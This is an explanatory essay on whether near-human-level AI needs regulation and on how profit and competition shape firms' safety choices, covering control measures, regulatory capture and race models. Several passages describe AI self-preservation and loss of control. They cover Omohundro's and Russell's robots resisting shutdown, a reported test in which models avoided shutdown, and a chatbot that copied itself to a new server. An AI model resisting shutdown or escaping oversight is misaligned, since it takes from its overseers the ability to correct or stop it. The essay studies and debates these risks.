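# Whether AI near human level needs control measures now, and what commercial incentives have to do with it

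## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), asked for limits on what they and their rivals may build. Critics replied that the companies were acting out of self-interest. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan put forward by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) explains the term as rules that giants can afford and startups can't.

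The exchange is part of an older dispute over whether AI near human level is dangerous enough to need binding checks now. The dispute is partly technical, but much of the rest is about what profit leads companies to do and whether governments would do any better.

### Human-level AI

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and scores AI models on them using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's results were uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

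Models have improved since then but are still uneven. Anthropic's newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during testing before its November 2026 release, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But when Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the group's standard for an employee. People also disagree about what counts as human-level AI. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that it is already here, as Erika Johnson of that university reported. Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good performance on tasks is not enough to show general intelligence. The need for control depends less on the label than on a model's particular abilities,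 since a model that can break into computers unaided is a hazard even if it lacks long-term memory.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

### Control measures, from mildest to strictest

Control measures are checks or limits on building or releasing AI, whether a law requires them or a firm adopts them. A voluntary commitment is a firm's public safety promise that no law enforces. One proposal can combine several measures. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law with risk assessments, tests and audits, resident inspectors and limits on speed.

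1. Disclosure. The firm must publish how it assesses danger and report what goes wrong, but it may still build what it likes. In another essay Amodei counts transparency laws among the steps that "are not enough".
2. Testing. The firm must check a model for named dangers. In June 2026 Amodei wanted compulsory tests for four of them, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research.
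3. Outside audit. The firm must let people it does not employ check its work. In the most intrusive version an embedded evaluator has ongoing, employee-like access and can examine how the firm trains a model as well as the finished product.
4. Liability. The firm must pay for the harm it causes. Nobody inspects anything beforehand; fear of the bill is supposed to make the firm careful. That fear has a ceiling, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.
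5. Licensing. The firm must get permission before it trains or releases a model. A power to block is milder, since the government has to make the case against a model. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would allow blocking only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to a *Politico* report that Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes.
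6. Speed limits. The firm must hold back the rate at which its AI improves. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes a voluntary form: the developer works out how fast it could advance and still be safe, and commits to go no faster, unless a demonstrably less cautious competitor would overtake it. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a firm may use a new model to develop the next one. Advocates call the general policy pacing, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AIs above a specified capability appear within a jurisdiction.
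7. Ban. The firm must not build systems of a certain kind, either for a time (a pause) or for good.

The order is approximate. Heavy liability can burden a firm more than a licence that officials grant to every applicant. Someone can also ask for the sixth measure without supporting the seventh. Amodei, for example, wants speed limits but calls a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable".

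### Three questions that people run together

The debate involves three questions: whether the danger is real and near, whether firms will limit it unaided, and whether governments would do better. An answer to one settles very little about the others. Sacks, for example, complained that safety rules impose fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb and small makers of custom models cannot. If he is right, that counts against a particular kind of government action, but it has no bearing on whether a model could escape its developer's control. Likewise, proof that a model is dangerous would not show that a licensing office could recognise the danger, or that politicians would leave the office alone. Four kinds of participant show how the answers combine.

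Market optimists think the danger from AI is small or remote, rely on customers and competitors to discipline firms, and expect officials to make matters worse. The investor Marc Andreessen published a programme of this kind in 2023. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he argued that companies large and small should build AI aggressively and without government interference. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) presents a more measured version, in which AI is one part of a worldwide digital economy and needs no controls of its own because the market constrains it like any other industry.

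Advocates of binding rules favour compulsory tests, audits and a power to block releases. They believe that the danger is real and that competition keeps firms from dealing with it on their own. Amodei took this position in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that the commercial race makes it increasingly hard to work on the risks of AI acting on its own, and that "the only solution is legislation". Many people outside the companies want laws too, and some want the companies kept out of the drafting. *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks mocked Amodei's idea as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s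 Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

A third participant distrusts the firms and doubts the talk of extinction, or at least thinks it a distraction. This participant wants to enforce existing law and regulate present harms such as surveillance. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk was again crowding out present dangers, and pointed to military AI that already helps to kill people. Karpf, who shares the distrust, cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) as saying that the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products do.

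Someone who fears states more than firms may accept every warning about AI and still oppose licensing. The Internet Governance Project recounts an episode that strengthens this fear. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to give the US government early access to their strongest models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the government lifted the ban on 30 June. Critics of the review scheme complained that it had no written standards or appeal process, that its benchmarks were secret, and that the government could retaliate against firms that declined to take part. By July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported, the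 latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had both received government approval before wide release. Someone with these worries will prefer liability in open court, or narrow written rules, to a system that depends on officials' discretion.

### Why firms might fail, and why regulators might

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so whoever causes it has too little reason to avoid it. The economist Bruce Yandle gives an example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). US rules put catalytic converters on cars to clean the exhaust, but the converters needed unleaded petrol, which was more expensive. Drivers who wanted to save money used leaded petrol instead, which ruined the converters and made the air dirtier for everyone nearby. An AI developer is in a similar position if it is paid for a model that a stranger then uses to attack a hospital, and the hospital bears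 the loss. The developer also has a stake in preventing this, since a disaster would hurt its reputation and sales. People dispute how far that private stake falls short of the whole cost.

A race to the bottom is competition in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals might. If two haulage firms are bidding for one contract, a firm that lets its drivers skip their rest can bid lower, and the other has to follow or lose the work. Both end up with tired drivers, and neither earns more because the price has fallen. Researchers have built formal models of when AI development goes this way. Amodei accepts that the pressure is "very real" but also describes a race to the top, in which one firm's safer practice pushes its rivals to match it. He tries to create this pressure through recruitment, by asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew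 them to Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take an interest in the practice. This is a company's own account of its good influence, and it doesn't show whether rivals would keep a practice once it began to reduce their sales.

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. In Yandle's oldest example, London weavers obtained a provision in the thirteenth-century Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to have the same dimensions as London's. The fixed costs Sacks describes can produce the same result today. If an audit costs every firm $5 million, that is 0.05% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion, but half the revenue of a startup with $10 million. Lawmakers can largely meet this objection by exempting small developers, but the exemption leaves a gap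 because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails.

Inspectors can be captured, meaning they come to serve the company they inspect, even if the company does no lobbying. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. If they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are inspecting. If they earn the same, he expects the money to come from funders deeply invested in that company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He contrasts it with bank supervision, where supervisors also work among a firm's employees, but the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines.

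### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle wrote his 1983 essay while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In an earlier government job reviewing proposed regulations, he had noticed that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. He illustrated this with American laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove legal competition for a day. Sincere and self-interested groups can therefore support the same rule, and a politician can please both.

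Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that self-interest shows in a rule's details. A bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday alcohol sales but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's best example is a 1977 US air pollution law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups celebrated the law, while western miners of low-sulphur coal lost their advantage. His warning signs include rules that require a particular technology when they could have set a target, and rules that treat newcomers more harshly than established firms.

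Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, on a podcast that his own investment firm sponsored, as Fortune (2023) reported. Yandle's warning signs are a more useful test than the name-calling, and the 2026 proposals have mixed results on it. Karpf observes that Amodei would have the government mandate testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already follows, which is just what Yandle warns about. A proposal to make firms wait before using a new model to help build its successor is harder to judge. The wait most burdens the firm whose models speed up its research most, but it may also preserve that firm's lead.

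The theory explains how a rule wins support, but not whether the rule does any good. A Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness no matter how much the bootleggers earn from it.

### Testimony and argument

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when they issued their warnings. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping products as so good that they're bad. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists. How much these interests should count depends on what the speaker is offering.

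Testimony is a claim that listeners must take on trust, such as "Our unreleased model frightens us." It is reasonable to give testimony less weight if the speaker profits from being believed, and more if the speaker loses by giving it. An argument is different because anyone can examine its premises and logic. Suppose an executive argues that safety tests take three months, that a new model can now help build its successor in two, and that firms will therefore start using models before they have finished testing them. A listener can dispute either number or the inference. Rejecting the argument because the executive owns shares is a fallacy called the circumstantial *ad hominem*.

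Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but still rejects self-regulation, because his objections about pay and enforcement would hold even if every executive had good intentions. Arguments that play down the danger should also be judged separately from their proponents' motives. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) called superintelligence remote and said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. The article discloses that Brookings receives donations from Meta, which develops AI. That is a reason to check the claim carefully, but the claim is dated because models have progressed since then, regardless of Meta's funding.

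In practice the two are often mixed. An argument for a speed limit may be valid but rest on a premise about what an unreleased model did in a company's own tests, which outsiders have to take on trust. They can fairly discount that premise, and the remedy is to let someone without a stake in the company examine the model.

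## 1960 to 2022: the first warnings, and the reply that nobody would build a dangerous machine

### Wiener and Good

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected a common reassurance about early computers, that people could always step in because a machine could produce only what they had put into it. He reported that programs that learned draughts from experience could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and that the programmers lost track of many of the steps behind a move. People might work out those steps eventually, but a machine that acts faster than its operator can do damage before they do. Wiener compared the operator to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall.

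Wiener therefore wanted people to be sure, before they started such a machine, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, its owner may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight from war games could do more harm, because it might win on points at the cost of national survival. Either machine could do this damage without being smarter than people, if it were fast and its purpose were badly chosen, so Wiener's warning covers AI well below human level. He proposed only that scientists imagine where new powers might lead and stop assuming that faster progress is always better.

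In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. This is the origin of the idea now called recursive self-improvement. Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early, a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The passage, quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, gives no reason to expect the machine to be docile.

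### Why a chess robot would resist the off switch

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that AI systems would tend to resist shutdown, acquire resources and protect their goals from change "unless explicitly counteracted". He called these tendencies drives. His example is a robot with a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that counts only games of chess won. The robot can't win games while it is off, so it will act to prevent shutdown. More computing power and money would help it win more games, so it has a reason to acquire them, by breaking into other computers if nothing in the score counts against that. It would even resist an engineer who wanted to make it play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

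Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that his nine-year-old nephew followed his argument easily, while people at his lectures stood up red in the face and screamed. Earlier, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he answered the roboticists who say "We can always unplug it!" and compared the chess robot to a human sociopath. Laws and police usually keep sociopaths from doing harm, he wrote, so people should give machines cooperative goals and build a legal and enforcement system for them.

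The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into two general theses in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant AI might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and gaining resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom (2012) objected to calling these goals "drives" because the word suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to file their tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they do want.

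To get from a chess robot to loss of control, the argument needs six steps:

1. Developers build AI systems that choose actions according to how well those actions serve some set of goals. Critics dispute this. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, said that such systems existed only in games and simple simulations, and philosophers still disagree about whether the description fits artificial agents.
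2. For most goals, a system is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, keeps the same goals and has more resources. Few people dispute this, though there are exceptions.
3. The system is capable enough to work this out. Few people dispute this for very advanced AI.
4. Nothing else the system values outweighs these advantages. Critics dispute this premise more than any other.
5. The system will therefore tend to resist shutdown and gather resources. This follows if the first four steps are true.
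6. It will do so to such a degree, and with such success, that people lose control. Critics dispute this too.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the second step a mathematical form in 2021, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises. They defined the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of possible goals, and proved that the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead towards situations with high power. Suppose a robot can go through one of two doors. One leads to shutdown, and the other to a corridor with three rooms, each offering a different outcome. If the robot's goal is equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes, the best route avoids shutdown three times out of four, even though the robot places no value on survival in itself. But developers do not pick goals at random, and preferring the corridor does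 not in itself harm anyone.

The fourth step is the weakest, because an agent can find something useful and still decline to pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The orthogonality thesis doesn't show that an AI would behave differently, because it is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will make. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that Bostrom supposed only that an AI *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals.

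Defenders of the argument reply that developers often give AI the wrong goal by accident. Thorstad recounts a case in which researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. He answers that modern language models understand instructions far better. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that models can understand what people mean, but a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of how it would act if it had real power and a long task.

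Bostrom's own qualifications bear on the sixth step. He noted that an agent without very advanced technology may find that extra resources are not worth acquiring, and that equally powerful rivals complicate the argument in ways he did not claim to understand. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The argument is therefore stronger for superintelligence than for AI at about human level, which would face billions of people and other AI systems of similar ability. Wiener's older worry about speed and wrong purposes does not depend on the AI being superintelligent.

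### The open letter of January 2015

Some of these concerns reached mainstream AI research soon after Bostrom's book. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published its *AI Open Letter*, which called research on making AI robust and beneficial "important and timely". More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's research director. An attached agenda listed problems to work on, including how people could fix a system after building it wrongly.

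The letter called for research and did not demand any law, licence or limit on what anyone could build. It mentioned law only as one of several academic fields that the research would draw on. This made it easy to sign, and the signatories included both Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who thought the press was overplaying the risks, and people who thought AI might end the human race. The signatures show that many experts thought the problem worth studying, but not whether they wanted governments to act.

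### The exchange of 2019

On 26 September 2019 LeCun and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued against the fear of an AI takeover in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. In their view, AI lacks the survival instinct that natural selection gave animals, so it will serve whatever goals people set. They added that intelligence and the drive to dominate don't always go together even in animals, since orangutans are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador did worry about AI weapons, lost jobs and inequality. They concluded that even in the worst case robots would remain under human command, and "we will have only ourselves to blame".

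LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the long public argument that followed. Russell replied that the essay had missed the point, because nobody needs to build in an instinct. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that disables the person. The robot's best strategy is to press the button, even without hatred or any wish for power. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

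LeCun gave five answers:

- Once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself.
- People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards.
- They would have to be incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding safeguards later.
- Every machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person who is far more intelligent than it is.
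- A second machine designed only to stop the first would win every time if it had similar computing power.

He compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that such a warning would be true, but saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

The earlier texts contain replies to two of these answers. Bostrom had considered an AI with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check its count for as long as doing so had no downside for it, so an AI that has finished its task will not always stop safely. Omohundro's chess robot example counters the idea of adding safeguards later, because a system that protects its goals would resist the correction. LeCun was confident in a guardian machine because he believed that specialised machines always beat general ones, but he gave no evidence for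 this in the thread. Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks who tried to mediate, took Russell to be worried that guardian machines would carry weapons and could have faulty goals.

Russell and LeCun could both feel they had won, because Russell was right about a robot with no penalty for disabling people, and LeCun was right if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering a coffee and 0 for everything else, and let *p* be the chance that the person switches it off first. Its expected score is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables the person, so disabling is better whenever *p* is above zero. LeCun wants the score to include a safeguard, such as a penalty *c* for disabling a person. Disabling then scores only 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*.

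But the penalty covers only the behaviour the designer thought of. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he objected that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan, since an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that he wanted to avoid this too. If the designer penalised violence but not forcefields, the robot could still prevent people from turning it off.

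### Whether corporations obey

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, asked why people would build machines that do not share their values. Russell answered that they do it "all the time". AI developers give their systems a fixed objective, such as the number of clicks on a social media post, and the system pursues it regardless of what else it damages. Much of the later argument was about companies.

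LeCun thought companies were a reason for confidence. He said people have been correcting badly aligned goals for millennia, by teaching children how to behave and by using laws to restrain adults, as well as corporations and governments, which he described as superhuman and superintelligent entities. He argued that machines should be easier to correct, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas a law can only reward or punish a person from outside. He admitted that control of corporations and governments sometimes fails and called this "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI".

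LeCun's example of successful correction was his own employer, Facebook. He wrote that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his own point. Facebook was not especially intelligent, he argued, but it reached billions of people for hours a day, and its engineers had still given it the wrong objective. They were able to change the objective, but they worked inside a profit-seeking corporation that nobody could switch off. LeCun found the story unremarkable because bad effects had appeared and the company had dealt with them.

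Russell's other example was the oil and coal industry. LeCun had said that people would have to design a threat to humanity's existence on purpose, and Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. By his account, fossil-fuel companies anticipated global warming five decades earlier and ran a campaign that defeated the rest of humanity in practice, although they lost the scientific argument. He said economists make essentially the same point about externalities as he was making about AI objectives. Governments can at least measure and tax pollution, but he thought it would be much harder to put a price on a system that manipulates what people want and believe.

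Both had something at stake, since LeCun was defending his employer's record and Russell had argued his case at length in a book, *Human Compatible*. Each is partly right. Law does restrain companies, which pay fines, recall products and install equipment they would never have bought voluntarily. Russell's picture of a corporation as a profit-maximising machine also leaves out the people inside it, who can object, resign or talk to a regulator. But LeCun's account of law leaves out the ability of companies to change the rules, which the fossil-fuel case shows. A rule works as an outside check only as long as the company cannot change it, and a rich company can lobby lawmakers and influence voters. A powerful AI that could persuade or deceive its overseers would have the same advantage.

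The comparison also weakens LeCun's point that engineers can edit a machine's objective. The engineers with access work for the company, so if the objective is profitable and mainly harms outsiders, it will change only if the company chooses to change it or is forced to. Bengio suggested using taxes to penalise companies that hurt the common good even when they break no law, and he wanted to keep any person, company or AI from gaining too much power. He was also the one who raised greed directly, asking how anyone could guarantee, even if safe designs exist, that nobody would release a dangerous one to gain power.

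### What the exchange settled

By the end, LeCun and Russell disagreed less than their tone suggested. LeCun said he understood that a task can give a machine a reason to preserve itself, but thought this would matter only "in a fantasy world" where brilliant engineers gave machines moronic objectives. He also accepted that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. He said they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

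Nobody in the thread offered a way to estimate that risk. Turner, whose later proof concerned this subject, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that both sides were confused and should have been debating how likely it is that power-seeking is the best strategy, or that an AI system learns it, given the goals it is likely to have. LeCun thought the whole discussion was premature. Until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous AI of non-trivial intelligence, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) put that line at the top.

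Researchers have since tested such systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time, although no one had told them to survive. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad adds that Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. He also notes that the experiment involved one task and no serious harm.

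These results support Russell's claim that a task alone can lead a system to avoid shutdown. They also support LeCun's claim that simple safeguards can work, though the same safeguard worked much better on one company's models than on another's. They do not show that AI has a general urge to survive. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, inferred such an urge from a test in which a chatbot copied itself to a new server. But Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the chatbot had been told to pursue its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered, so the testers had in effect supplied the fourth step of the argument.

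### When "nobody would build it" is a good answer

LeCun's remark about stupidity is a prediction about how companies will behave, which no fact about coffee robots can confirm. It holds only if developers can usually recognize a bad objective in advance. Facebook's highly skilled engineers still chose measures that they later had to drop. LeCun did not claim that developers would foresee everything, so his case depends mostly on their ability to fix mistakes afterwards.

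LeCun pointed out that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts, and that people learned from the accidents. This works if each accident leaves people able to learn from it and they can fix the fault before the next one. Wiener had doubted that people could keep up with machines that act much faster than they do. In his last comment in the thread, Bengio added that a more capable agent can more easily exploit gaps in its rules, and that the damage from each gap grows with the agent's power, so society may get little warning.

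The company also has to want to make the repair. Wiener's factory owner would pay for his own unsold bottles, so he has good reason to stop the machine once he notices the problem. If Russell's account is right, the fossil-fuel companies saw the harm coming and had decades to respond, but most of the harm fell on other people and they carried on. Richard Mallah, another participant in the thread, said there were strong social and economic pressures to make money from AI before it was safe enough.

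Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, later made this pressure part of the argument. Two premises of his 2021 version, as Thorstad sets it out, are that there will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. A company in that position might release a dangerous system because it mistook it for a safe one, or because it knowingly accepted the risk for the profit. Companies are less likely to knowingly take such a risk with AI than with oil, since their own staff would be among the victims if people lost control of a powerful system. But they may still go ahead if they think the chance of that is small and the profit is large and immediate.

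## Models of whether competition leaves room for safety, 2013 to 2026

A company deciding whether to release a risky system has to consider what its rivals will do. Since 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of that decision and have reached opposite conclusions about whether competition leaves room for safety. Their conclusions depend on the models' assumptions, so most of the argument is about how closely real AI companies resemble the firms in the models.

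### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

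A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of the *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra chance *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

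*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

and every team chooses complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, it is zero for two teams and 60% for five. A larger *µ* also makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

More information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and a *µ* of 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that learns it is weak tries to compensate by taking fewer precautions. A leader that sees a rival close behind can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. The winner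 is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hits every team equally. At full enmity, a team that loses the race gets zero, the same as in a disaster. The teams choose only once and cannot react to each other, and the model has no customers or courts to punish careless teams.

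### An invented example with two firms

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off each firm faces. Two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the chance of disaster is 1%. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time and the chance of disaster is 5%. If both are fast, each again wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is 9%. Each firm loses 100 in a disaster, so its expected payoff is its expected winnings minus its expected loss from disaster. Two careful firms, for example, each expect 50 − 1 = 49.

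| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 49 each | A gets 15, B gets 75 |
| **Firm A is fast** | A gets 75, B gets 15 | 41 each |

Firm A does better by going fast whether Firm B is careful (75 instead of 49) or fast (41 instead of 15). Firm B reasons the same way, so without a rule requiring care, both go fast and get 41 each. With such a rule, each would get 49.

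Going fast raises a firm's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which is worth 30, but it also raises the chance of disaster by 4 points. Care is therefore the better choice only if each firm would lose at least 750 in a disaster, since 4% of 750 is 30.

A court could try to supply the missing cost by making firms compensate the victims. But a firm worth 400 can pay no more than that, and lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Even if a disaster would cost it 400, a firm expects to earn 14 more by going fast than by being careful, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore go fast and expect 14 each, although they could expect 46 each if both were careful. Liability lowers their expected earnings without reducing the risk. If a disaster would also cost the rest of the world 10,000, their choice adds 800 to the expected harm to outsiders, compared with a prize of 100.

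### More rivals and bigger prizes

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry as a whole shifts resources towards speed, and disaster becomes more likely. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects reaching human-level AI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

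A company can race while asking for rules without being hypocritical. Bueno de Mesquita told the school that firms may call for industry-wide rules because they want relief from the pressure to keep up, not necessarily out of public-minded restraint. Both firms in the invented example would vote for a rule for that reason. Their behaviour is consistent, though this does not show that any particular company is sincere. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies a related model to the US and China, which are speeding up investment while acknowledging the danger.

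Having fewer firms is not always safer. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes how a few large firms with monopoly profits could afford to build more powerful, and possibly more dangerous, models sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors agree that richer firms would build such models sooner, but find that extra resources per firm make disaster less likely when the number of firms is below a critical level and more likely when it is above. They therefore see a case for limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. They also see merit in a cautious public AI project that would encourage private firms to slow down.

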